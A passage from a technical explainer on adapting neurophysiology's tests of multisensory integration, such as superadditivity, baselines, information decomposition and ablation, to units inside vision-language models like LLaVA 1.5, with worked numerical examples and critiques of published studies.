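A threshold is probably not the whole explanation in real cells. With equal inputs, the enhancement index of the unit above never falls below 100%, but the average in Alvarado's cats was under 40% with the strongest stimuli. *A cellular mechanism for inverse effectiveness in multisensory integration* (2017) recorded from cells in the tectum, the colliculus's counterpart in many other vertebrates. The multisensory index averaged 4.34 in cells whose single inputs were too weak to make them fire, and 0.12 in cells whose single inputs were strong enough. The study attributes the large effect to NMDA receptors, which pass more current when a cell is already partly excited, but a model unit can be superadditive without such a mechanism.

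### The baseline needs its own run

The interaction contrast for a unit uses all four core conditions:

contrast = a(both) − a(image) − a(text) + a(neither)

For both raw spike counts and a model's activations, calculating AV − A − V + B gives the same result as first subtracting the baseline, B, from each of the other three responses. A physiologist can measure the baseline just before each stimulus, but a model has no such period. Its baseline has to come from the "neither" run, in which the dog is painted out and the question contains a neutral noun.

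Leaving out the response to neither input can change the result. Suppose a unit outputs v + t + 3, where 3 is a constant bias. If each input is 2 when present and 0 when absent, the unit outputs 3 for neither, 5 for each alone and 7 for both. The two single responses add up to 10, so the unit looks subadditive by 3. The full contrast is 7 − 5 − 5 + 3 = 0, which is correct for a unit that only adds. A negative bias would make the unit look superadditive instead.

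Ghosh and Butler include a short Python function that compares a neuron's combined firing rate with the sum of its single-modality rates. The function has no baseline term, so it works only if the user has already subtracted spontaneous firing. Someone who borrows the code could easily make the mistake of running it on raw activations.

EEG researchers have the same problem with brain activity unrelated to the senses. Sorati and Behne (2021), in *Considerations in Audio-Visual Interaction Models*, recorded from 40 people who saw a hand press a piano key, heard the note, or both. They tried the common comparison of AV − V with A, in which that activity cancels on one side but not on the other. They also included a control with a silent grey screen and compared

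AV − V with A − control

The difference between the two sides is the interaction contrast. The methods gave different patterns of results, and Sorati and Behne conclude that they aren't interchangeable. In EEG, a filter can remove slow background activity, so some researchers consider the control unnecessary. That reasoning doesn't apply to a unit's bias, which has no frequency to filter out.

### Before or after the activation function

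With inputs of 0.8, the threshold unit's total before the threshold is −1 with neither input, −0.2 with either one alone and 0.6 with both. The contrast is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 0. After the threshold, the contrast is 0.6. The unit is therefore additive if the experimenter records before the threshold and superadditive if the experimenter records after it.

The interaction contrast is worth recording both before and after the activation function. The value before the function is a weighted sum, w · x, so its contrast can differ from zero only if x already carries an interaction from attention or an earlier layer. The contrast after the function also includes any interaction added by the function's nonlinearity. An electrode outside a biological neuron allows only the second kind of measurement, because it records spikes, which come after the cell's threshold.

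LLaVA 1.5 uses a smooth activation function instead of a sharp threshold, but the effect is similar. If the total starts at zero and each input adds 1, the output is 0.73 for one input and 1.76 for both, so the contrast is 0.30. If each input adds 5, the contrast falls to 0.07. The function curves the other way far below zero. With a starting total of −6 and inputs of 1.5, the contrast is about −0.06, so a unit can be slightly subadditive even when its inputs add together and have the same sign.

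### Units that multiply

Many current models have gated units, which multiply two weighted sums. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed the version called SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. LLaVA 1.5 has gated units as well. Each one computes

h = f(g) × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x

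The model then multiplies h by a third list of weights, w_out, and adds the result to the vector at that position. When g is large and positive, f(g) is close to g, so h is close to g × u.

If the image contributes v and the text t to both factors, and f(g) is replaced by g for simplicity, the product is

(v + t)² = v² + t² + 2vt

The image alone gives v², the text alone gives t², and the two together give (v + t)², so the contrast is the cross term, 2vt. With v = 2 and t = 3, the responses are 4 to the image, 9 to the text and 25 to both, and the contrast is 12. With the real activation function, the contrast is 12.7.

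Unlike the threshold unit, this unit does not show inverse effectiveness. When v and t are equal, the combined response is four times the single response, so the enhancement index is 300% at any strength. The excess over the sum grows with the inputs, while in the threshold unit it stopped growing at 1.

The two factors can receive different contributions. If the image contributes v to the gate only, and the text contributes t to the other factor only, then each input alone gives zero and the two together give vt. Text alone cannot activate this unit, however strong it is. The threshold unit with inputs of 0.8 also responded only to the pair, but a strong enough text input would have activated it without the image. Testing one modality at high strength can therefore help distinguish a multiplying unit from a threshold unit.

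*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared these weights in 12 language models, including Llama 2 7B, from which LLaVA 1.5's language model is derived. In most units, w_gate and w_in were close to perpendicular, so the two factors depend on different directions in the vector x, and the formula with 2vt is a special case.

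It may still be fairly common. Gerstner and Schütze also describe "double checking", in which two perpendicular sets of weights respond to the same concept. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but a vector along (1, 1) contributes equally to both. If a picture of a dog and the word "dog" both add to x along such a direction, the contrast is again 2vt. The contrast would also be 2vt if a second mention of a dog in the text replaced the picture.

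### A sign that can be flipped

Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a gated unit's behaviour unchanged. The first reversal turns h into −h, and the second cancels it before the result reaches the rest of the model. Every answer the model gives stays the same, but the unit's recorded activations change sign:

| | Original weights | Both signs reversed |
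|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Image alone | 4 | −4 |
| Text alone | 9 | −9 |
| Both | 25 | −25 |
| Both, minus the larger single response | +16 | −21 |
| Interaction contrast | +12 | −12 |
| Enhancement index | 178% | 525% |

By the maximum criterion, the first version shows enhancement and the second shows depression. By the additive criterion, the first is superadditive and the second is subadditive. The enhancement index instead gives an even larger enhancement for the reversed unit, because its formula divides one negative number by another. A neuron cannot be reversed this way, because it cannot fire a negative number of spikes.

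The size of h is arbitrary too. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes how multiplying w_in by any positive number and dividing w_out by the same number leaves the model's function unchanged. Multiplying w_in by ten would make the unit's contrast ten times as large, so a ranking of units by raw contrast partly reflects how the weights happen to be scaled. Kim notes that some compression methods routinely rescale paired weights in this way. A compressed copy of a model could therefore produce a different ranking.

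Kim focuses on gradients, which measure how a model's error changes when its weights change. Two versions of one text classifier made identical predictions, but a pruning method removed different attention heads from each. The pruned versions scored 51% and 95%. The experiment involved attention rather than gated units, but it shows how much damage researchers can do by ranking components on an arbitrary scale.

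One remedy is to record f(g), as Xu and colleagues did. The gate's weights are outside both of these symmetries. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that rescaling them alone would change what the network computes, because the activation function doesn't scale in proportion to its input. So f(g) has a fixed sign and size. But it omits the other factor, so it misses any interaction that arises from multiplying the two.

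Another remedy is to multiply h by the unit's direct effect on some output, such as how far w_out favours "yes" over "no". Reversing the signs or rescaling the weights doesn't alter the product, because the changes to the two numbers cancel. The product applies only to that output, though, and leaves out the unit's effects through later layers.

### Negative and tiny responses

Even with the signs settled, activations can be negative, unlike spike counts. If a photograph lowers a unit's activation by 2, a word lowers it by 1 and the pair lowers it by 4, the two inputs reinforce each other. The usual formula would use −1 as the numerically larger response and give an index of 300%, but the contrast would be −1, which would classify the response as subadditive.

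Setting negative values to zero isn't a good solution. Gerstner and Schütze found a unit in OLMo-7B, an open language model, that promotes the word "again" after words such as "once". It does so when its gate is slightly negative, a range researchers often treat as zero.

The enhancement index is unstable for nearly silent neurons and even more unstable for artificial activations, which have no smallest step comparable to a spike. If the photograph raises the activation by 0.01, the word doesn't change it, and the two together raise it by 0.5, the index is 4,900%.

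A better summary is the contrast divided by its standard deviation across photographs. This is a version of Cohen's d, which *The Principle of Inverse Effectiveness in Multisensory Integration* recommends for brain data. Rescaling the weights doesn't affect it, and it doesn't require dividing by a single response. The enhancement index is still useful for units whose larger single response is reliably positive and well above the baseline.

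### Division inside a transformer

In the normalisation model of the brain, a cell adds its inputs, and the activity of the surrounding population divides the sum. Transformers contain two kinds of division that look similar to this, and both can create interactions before a signal reaches the unit.

The first is layer normalisation, the step in which LLaVA divides each token's vector by its own size. Suppose the vector has unrelated content of size 3, and the photograph and the word each add 4 in the direction the unit responds to. Apart from a constant factor, the unit then receives 4/5 = 0.80 from either input and 8/√73 = 0.94 from both, so the enhancement index is 17%. If each input adds only 0.3, the index is 97%, so normalisation also produces inverse effectiveness, without a threshold.

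In this example the response is always below the sum. The brain model with an exponent of 2 computes roughly

E² / (α² + average of E²)

and layer normalisation is close to the square root of that. The unrelated content plays the part of the constant α. But the squaring that made the brain model superadditive is missing.

Layer normalisation can also make a unit look modulatory. Suppose the word adds 4 in the unit's direction and the photograph adds 12 in a direction where the unit has zero weight. The photograph still lowers the unit's input from 0.80 to 4/13, or 0.31. A cell in the brain model can behave the same way when its weight for sound is zero.

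However, the division in the brain model uses the responses of other cells in the same population, which theorists typically think requires sideways or feedback connections, according to Ghosh and Butler. Layer normalisation uses the entries of a single token's vector, before the units have responded. High activations at the image patches therefore don't suppress units at the question mark unless attention carries information from the patches to that position.

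Attention contains the second division. It turns the scores s of the available tokens into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / Σ e^(sₖ)

Here, token positions compete for attention weight, so the response to both inputs can fall below the sum of the separate responses. Suppose there are 100 tokens with scores of zero. The dog in the photograph raises one token's score to 2, and the word "dog" raises another's to 2. If a token contributes a value of 1 when its score is raised and nothing otherwise, the attention output is 0.069 for the photograph or the word alone and 0.131 for both, slightly less than the sum.

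Now suppose that the photograph and the word each add 2 to the score of the same token, whose value is always 1. The result is 0.01 with neither, 0.069 with either alone and 0.355 with both, which gives a contrast of 0.23. Attention can therefore be strongly superadditive as well as subadditive, because the exponential turns addition of scores into multiplication.

Each score is the product of a query, from the position that receives information, and a key, from the position that supplies it. At the question mark, the query can depend on the word "dog", while the key at an image patch depends on what the patch shows. A picture and a question could plausibly interact here. But the same attention head could also match two words this way, so an experimenter would still need the control with two texts.

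### Where the uncertainty comes from

A model's activations don't vary between runs of the same input, so repeating a run 20 times would give a standard error of practically zero, and even a tiny contrast would appear significant. The test would show only that the contrast isn't zero for that photograph and question.

To learn whether a unit responds this way to dogs in general, the experimenter has to sample photographs and wordings. The calculation is simpler than for a neuron because the four core runs can share one photograph, whereas light trials and sound trials have no natural pairing. The experimenter can therefore calculate a contrast for each photograph, which largely cancels the park's own effect on the unit.

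With n photographs, an average contrast of m and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is

t-value = m / (s / √n)

The sample size is the number of photographs. If the experimenter asks five versions of the question about each of 200 photographs, the 1,000 contrasts aren't independent, so the experimenter should first average the five contrasts for each photograph. If every question contains the word "dog", the result applies only to dogs, however many photographs there are, and a claim about animals in general would need a sample of different animals.

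Results can also vary between models, and sampling photographs doesn't measure that variation. Ghosh and Butler note that networks trained with different random seeds can learn different representations, and they recommend reporting how often a result appears across networks. Few laboratories can afford to train a large VLM several times, so most results will apply to one set of weights.

### Many tokens and many units

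A unit has an activation at every token, but the experimenter needs one number per run. Choosing one position in advance, such as the question mark, avoids having to combine the activations. Otherwise, whether the experimenter uses the average or the maximum affects the result.

Suppose the photograph raises a unit's activation from 0 to 4 at one token, the word raises it from 0 to 4 at another, and the pair does both. Averaged over the two tokens, the responses are 2, 2 and 4, which is additive. The maximum is 4 in all three runs, which makes the unit look subadditive. The average can also mislead, because an excess at one token can cancel a shortfall at another, just as superadditive and subadditive cells cancel within a voxel. It is best to calculate the contrast at each token before averaging, and to look at the separate values as well. The sample size is still the number of photographs,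 so measuring ten tokens in each of 200 photographs gives a sample of 200.

Selecting samples by their activations, as Xu and colleagues did, causes a different bias. If an experimenter chose the photographs with the highest combined responses and then ran the other three conditions on them, this selection would inflate the combined response. Using half of the photographs to select units or images and the other half to test them removes this bias.

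Even if all 352,256 units in LLaVA 1.5 were additive, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 17,600 false positives. Testing each unit at both the noun and the question mark would double that number.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. To pass, each unit then needs a p-value below about 0.00000014, which with 200 photographs means a t-value of about 5.5. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, but it misses many real interactions.

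The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no larger than

0.05 × k / 352,256

That unit and all those before it pass. On average, no more than about 5% of the units that pass should be false positives, if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. If 20,000 units passed, we would expect at most about 1,000 of them to be additive.

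Units in a network are often strongly correlated, so a shuffling test is a useful check. For each photograph, the experimenter randomly keeps or reverses the signs of all 352,256 contrasts together, then records the largest t-value across all units, ignoring sign. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how large the biggest t-value tends to be by chance. A unit passes if its own t-value is larger than 95% of the recorded values. Reversing all the contrasts for a photograph together preserves the correlations between units. The test assumes that, in an additive unit, positive and negative contrasts of the same size are equally likely.

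Almost no unit with a curved activation function is exactly additive, so with enough photographs nearly all of them could pass, even with these corrections. The experimenter should therefore also set a minimum size for the contrast in advance, such as half a standard deviation.

### One unit, scored from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. They represent one unit's activations at the question mark for eight photographs, recorded as f(g) to fix their sign and scale.

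| Photograph | Neither | Image only | Text only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

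The unit's average response above baseline is 0.8 to the image, 0.5 to the text and 1.9 to both. The responses to the image alone and the text alone are reliable, with t-values of about 9 and 13, so the unit is the counterpart of a bimodal neuron. The enhancement index is 100 × (1.9 − 0.8) / 0.8, or 138%. The combined response exceeds the response to the image alone for every photograph, with a t-value of 9.7, so the unit easily passes the maximum criterion.

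The contrast for the additive criterion averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Dividing 0.34 by √8 gives a standard error of 0.12, so the t-value is 5.0 (p = 0.0016). Cohen's d is about 1.75, well above the minimum of half a standard deviation. Without the baseline, the excess over the sum would have been only 0.2, with a t-value of 1.6, and the unit would have seemed additive.

If this were the only unit tested, it would count as superadditive. But if all 352,256 units were additive, about 580 would have a p-value this small by chance, so the unit fails the Bonferroni correction. With 200 photographs and the same average and spread, the t-value would be about 25 and the unit would pass.

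For these activations, g, the total before the activation function, has averages of 0.61, 1.47, 1.17 and 2.49, which give a contrast of 0.46. If g had been additive, the curve of the activation function would have produced a contrast of only about 0.1 in the activations. So most of the interaction was already in the vector that reached the unit.

Finally, the experimenter replaces the dog photograph with a sentence about a dog, keeps the painted-out park in every run, and repeats the four conditions. Suppose the average contrast is now 0.5, which differs from the original by 0.1 with a standard error of 0.13. The unit is then about as superadditive for two texts as for an image and a text, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the interaction depends on combining modalities.

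## Which other measures detect cross-modal interaction in a model?

Researchers can remove the interaction from a model's scores and check whether accuracy falls. They can also divide the information in an output among the image, the text and their combination, or disable units and see which tasks the model does worse on. A unit that only adds an image signal to a text signal shows no interaction under the first method, but the second can assign it as much "synergy" as a unit whose output depends entirely on the combination of the two.

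### Replacing a model with the best sum

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, start with a trained model that gives each possible answer a score. They run it on every image paired with every text, including pairs that don't belong together. They then replace the score for text t and image v with

average score for t over all images + average score for v over all texts − average of all scores

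One measure replaces a model's scores with the sum of an image function and a text function that is provably closest to them in squared error. If accuracy falls after the replacement, the model was using interactions between image and text to get answers right.

For LXMERT, accuracy on VQA2 fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. VQA2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a large drop was expected. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4%, so the sum still captured something useful.

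Hessel and Lee then tried seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet. Removing the interactions had essentially no effect on the score in six of them and lowered it from 53.4 to 51.0 in the seventh. On one set of tweets, their best model was 80.9% accurate and a simple additive model 76.1%. The best model still scored 80.7% without interactions, so its advantage must have come mostly from handling the image or the text better separately.

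This is the additive criterion applied to behaviour. The scored unit from the previous section had average activations of 0.4 with neither input, 1.2 with the image, 0.9 with the text and 2.3 with both. The best additive prediction for "both" is the mean activation with the image present (1.75) plus the mean with the text present (1.6) minus the overall mean (1.2). This gives 2.15, which is 0.15 too low. The predictions for the other three conditions are also off by 0.15, a quarter of the interaction contrast of 0.6.

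An interaction can be present without affecting any decision, so accuracy adds information that the contrast lacks. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if the picture and the question both contain a dog, and 0 otherwise. Its contrast is 1, so it is superadditive. If the four conditions are equally common, the best-fitting sum of a picture term and a question term gives 0.75 for both, 0.25 for either alone and −0.25 for neither. A cut-off at 0.5 then recovers every answer. Hessel and Lee report that a sum can fit 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one image feature and one text feature, a count that must allow for a cut-off like this. The exceptions are exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one feature is present, and its opposite. For exclusive-or, the best sum is 0.5 in every condition, so no cut-off can separate the answers.

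An experimenter could adapt the method to one unit by replacing the answer scores with the unit's activation at the question mark. With 200 photographs and 200 questions, this would take 40,000 runs. The result would be the share of the unit's variation that can't be reproduced by adding an effect of the photograph to an effect of the question. The experimenter wouldn't need a blank image or a painted-out dog, since every run has a real photograph and a real question. However, many of the questions wouldn't fit the photographs they are paired with, and the result would depend on which photographs and questions are in the set.

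No published study appears to have used this method on a current VLM. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*. They gave three Cambrian-1 models, released in 2024, questions from 23 benchmarks, replaced the image, the question or both with random ones, and took a majority vote of the three models. The models depended purely on the combination of image and question in only four benchmarks. On GQA, the models scored 26 points above chance with the right question and a random image.

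These swaps show how far one input alone is enough. They don't show whether a model given both inputs does more than add them, so a model could still lose a lot of accuracy under Hessel and Lee's test on a benchmark that fails this one.

InterSHAP, a related score, measures interaction as a share of the model's total response. With two inputs, its interaction term is half the interaction contrast. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) gives an example in which a model outputs 0.4 for one input, 0.6 for the other and 1.05 for both. The contrast is 0.05, so the interaction term is 0.025, or about 2.4% of the total. The share depends on both the task and the training. *InfMasking* (2026) reports that a new training method raised it from 0.25% to 8.91% on one set of memes and from 3.81% to 6.73% on another. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies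 the same idea to individual image patches and words, which could show which part of a picture interacts with which part of a question.

### Dividing up the information

The glioma study takes a negative interaction score as a sign that the two inputs are redundant. Information theorists define redundancy differently. They begin with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Partial information decomposition then divides the information that two inputs give about an output into four parts. As *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) sets out,

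information from both = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

information from the image = R + U₁

information from the text = R + U₂

R is redundant information, which either input can supply. U₁ is information unique to the image, and U₂ is information unique to the text. S is synergistic information, available only from the two together.

Exclusive-or is the standard example of synergy. Suppose the picture shows a dog half of the time and, independently, the question mentions a dog half of the time. A unit that computes exclusive-or is active when the picture shows a dog or the question mentions one, but not both. Neither the picture nor the question alone helps to predict the unit's activation, but together they determine it, so the one bit of information they provide about the activation is all synergy.

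The three equations contain four unknown parts, so researchers need another rule to determine one of them, and they disagree about which rule to use. Williams and Beer proposed the original rule, I_min, in 2010. For each value of the output, it takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two inputs provide about that value. Redundancy is the average of these smaller amounts over the values. Bertschinger and colleagues proposed another rule in 2014. They consider every way the two inputs could vary together without changing how each one relates to the output, and find the case in which the inputs together provide the least information about the output. Synergy is the difference between the information the inputs actually provide together and that minimum.

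The table applies both rules to three simple units.

| Unit | Interaction contrast | Parts under Bertschinger's rule (bits) | Parts under I_min (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | −2 | 1 synergistic | 1 synergistic |
| v + t | 0 | 0.5 redundant, 1 synergistic | 0.5 redundant, 1 synergistic |
| v + 2t | 0 | 1 unique to each input | 1 redundant, 1 synergistic |

The unit that computes v + t is additive and informative about both modalities, yet it has as much synergy as exclusive-or. Whatever the rule, the synergy must be at least half a bit if redundancy can't be negative, because the two inputs together give 1.5 bits about the activation and each alone gives 0.5. Someone who knows only that the picture shows a dog can't tell whether the activation will be 1 or 2. Synergy here means that you need both inputs to predict the output, which is true of most sums.

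The rules give different results for v + 2t. Its activation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value reveals what both the picture and the question contained. Bertschinger's rule gives one unique bit to each input, which seems right. I_min counts one bit as redundant because both inputs provide the same amount of information, although the information is different. Other rules are also in use. For example, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) uses one from Mages and colleagues (2024).

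Researchers usually calculate synergy by subtracting the other parts of the information from the total, as *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) explains, so any error in those parts also affects the synergy estimate.

For a single unit, the decomposition has one clear advantage over superadditivity. Reversing a gated unit's sign or rescaling its weights doesn't change how much information its activation carries, so the parts of the decomposition stay the same. But activations are continuous and a model has no trial-to-trial noise, so nearly every photograph gives a different value. An experimenter would have to sort the activations into bins first, and the result would depend on how the bins were chosen.

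### Two decompositions of the same model

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied Bertschinger's rule to 26 VLMs on four multiple-choice benchmarks in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*. Their inputs were the average image vector and the average text vector, and their output was the model's probabilities for the answer options. To get the model's response to one input alone, they replaced the other input's vectors with noise that had the same average and spread.

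Models with more synergy were more accurate on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning (correlation 0.75), and on POPE, which tests for false reports of objects (0.74). They also lost more accuracy when the team removed the image (0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE). The correlations were weaker on a medical benchmark and on a second test of false reports. When the team retrained LLaVA 1.5, synergy stayed low while the projector learned to align images with text, then rose once training on visual instructions began.

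Xiu and colleagues found a surge of synergy in the last layer and a sharp drop in language-unique information. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about LLaVA 1.5. Using I_min on six kinds of GQA question, they found that about 82% of the information in the last layer was unique to language. They reported synergy below 2%, although the averages in their table come to about 6%.

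The choice of rule may explain some of this, but the two teams also defined "language" differently. Xiu and colleagues took the text vectors from the model's input. Wu and colleagues took the vectors at the question's positions in each layer, where attention has already brought in information from the image. The information they call language-unique can therefore include visual information, as they acknowledge, and they describe the model as translating vision into language. Wu and colleagues also used the correct answer as the target, while Xiu and colleagues used the model's own prediction.

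The amounts that Wu and colleagues report may also be unreliable. Their four parts add up to about 22 bits on average, but GQA has about 1,800 possible answers, and a choice among that many can carry at most about 11 bits. When they blocked attention from the question to the image in LLaVA 1.6, they predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise, but all three rose in only two of the six tasks. In one of the other four, language-unique information grew by 9.5%, which they describe as compensation. It is hard to see how the question's token positions could carry more information about the answer after losing nearly all access to the image.

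### Disabling units

A unit can have a large contrast or high synergy even if the model's performance does not depend on it. Researchers test for this dependence by disabling units and measuring how much performance drops, as several of the teams that label multimodal neurons have done.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, used 12,000 photographs and four tasks: answering a question, reading text inside a marked box, writing a caption and picking the right caption. To find the attention heads that mattered most for each task, they replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads' outputs and measured how far performance fell. They then scored each unit by how strongly its output at the last token favoured the correct answer, and by how much that support shrank when they disturbed the important heads. They silenced the top 1% of units and tested the model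 on 3,000 photographs they hadn't used to choose the units.

| How the team chose the 1% of units | Average loss, LLaVA 1.5 | Average loss, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the answer, using the important heads | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Support for the answer, ignoring the heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Highest average activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Most often active | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| At random | 1.2% | 2.0% |

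High activation is evidently a poor guide to which neurons the model needs, which is another reason for caution about labels based on activation alone. However, the comparison favours the new method, because that method uses the correct answers and the activation rankings don't. For question answering, the team also tested four rankings that aren't based on activation alone. The best of these caused losses of 20.8% in LLaVA and 24.5% in Qwen, compared with 27.3% and 36.5% for the new method.

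The damage was quite selective. Silencing the units that ranked highly only for answering questions and picking captions cut Qwen's performance on questions by 26.0%, while silencing those that ranked highly only for reading text improved it by 3.4%. But this is selectivity between tasks, and all four tasks combine an image with written instructions, so the results can't show whether a unit handles images, text or the combination.

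A multisensory version would need a text-only task, an image-only task and a combined one, ideally all with yes-or-no answers so that the same units produce the reply:

- **Text only:** "Is a dog a mammal?", with no picture or an irrelevant one.
- **Image only:** "Is there an animal in the picture?", with the same wording every time.
- **Combined:** "Is there a dog in the picture?", with the animal in the question changing from run to run.

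If silencing a group of units lowered the model's score by 2 points on the first task, 3 on the second and 15 on the third, the group would probably be helping to combine the inputs. The tasks would have to be about equally hard for the model beforehand, since a model that can barely do a task may fail it after almost any damage. The experimenter would also need to silence random units for comparison.

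Removing a unit that integrates vision and text may change nothing if other units compute the same interaction. Removal can also wrongly suggest that a unit integrates the two. For example, a unit that carries only visual information could be needed most in the combined task because a later unit multiplies its signal by one from the text.

Fixing a unit at a chosen value is more precise than silencing it. The scored unit had an activation of 2.3 with both inputs, and without the interaction its activation would have been 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.7. An experimenter could run the model with both inputs, hold the unit at 1.7 and measure how much the score for "yes" changes. This would remove the interaction but keep the unit's separate responses to the image and the text, so it would test whether the model uses the interaction. Changing one unit will rarely change the model's answer, so the score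 is a better measure than accuracy.

### Comparing models to find multimodal sites in the brain

Researchers can also look for interaction by testing which kind of model best predicts a brain recording. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) used recordings from 1,090 electrodes inside the brains of seven young people with epilepsy watching feature films. The team gave networks a film frame and a sentence of dialogue, then used the networks' internal vectors to predict the voltage at each electrode. They counted an electrode as multimodal if networks trained on both images and text predicted its voltage significantly better than networks trained on only one.

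They ran each comparison at two kinds of moment, when a word began and when the scene changed.

| Test | Passed at word onsets | Passed at scene changes | Passed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any multimodal or joined model beats every single-modality model | 213 (19.5%) | 60 (5.5%) | 12 (1.1%) |
| An image network trained with captions beats one trained without | 218 (20.0%) | 73 (6.7%) | 28 (2.6%) |

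The study's main figure of 141 electrodes, or 12.9%, is the average of the four counts in the middle columns. If an electrode must pass at both kinds of moment, the share falls to between 1% and 3%.

The comparison in the second row is well controlled, because the two image networks have the same design and training pictures. But both receive only the film frame, so an electrode could pass this test because training with captions produces better object categories, even if language never affected its voltage. A physiologist would not count that as evidence of two inputs.

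The last test is closer to the additive criterion. For the 12 electrodes that passed the first comparison at both kinds of moment, the team tested whether a multimodal network also predicted the voltage better than two models that only joined image and text vectors. Predicting a voltage from joined vectors amounts to adding a function of the image and a function of the text. According to the study's text, all 12 passed, but its table gives 28, which can't be right if only 12 were eligible.

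This isn't conclusive, because a multimodal network could predict an electrode best by representing the image or the sentence better, without any interaction, as Hessel and Lee's tweets show. The team checked for this and found that their multimodal networks were worse than the others at predicting the next word and at classifying scenes. That makes this explanation less likely, but a network can be worse at those tasks and still predict a particular electrode better. A more direct test would be to run the winning network on mismatched frames and sentences and replace its predictions with the best sum.

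### Where the measures disagree

| Unit | Measure that suggests an interaction | Measure that does not | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds equal signals from image and text | Synergy | Interaction contrast, additive projection | Predicting a sum takes both inputs |
| Active only when picture and question both contain a dog | Interaction contrast | Accuracy after additive projection | A sum with a cut-off gives the same answers |
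| Active when picture and question disagree | Synergy, additive projection | A search for superadditivity | The response to both is below the sum |
| One of ten units that compute the same interaction | Interaction contrast, synergy | Removal | The other nine make up for its loss |
| Carries a visual signal that a later unit multiplies by one from the text | Removal, if the combined task suffers most | Interaction contrast | The interaction happens in the later unit |
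| Recognises objects in pictures and receives no text | Better prediction by an image network trained with captions | Interaction contrast | Captions shaped the predicting network but are not an input to the unit |
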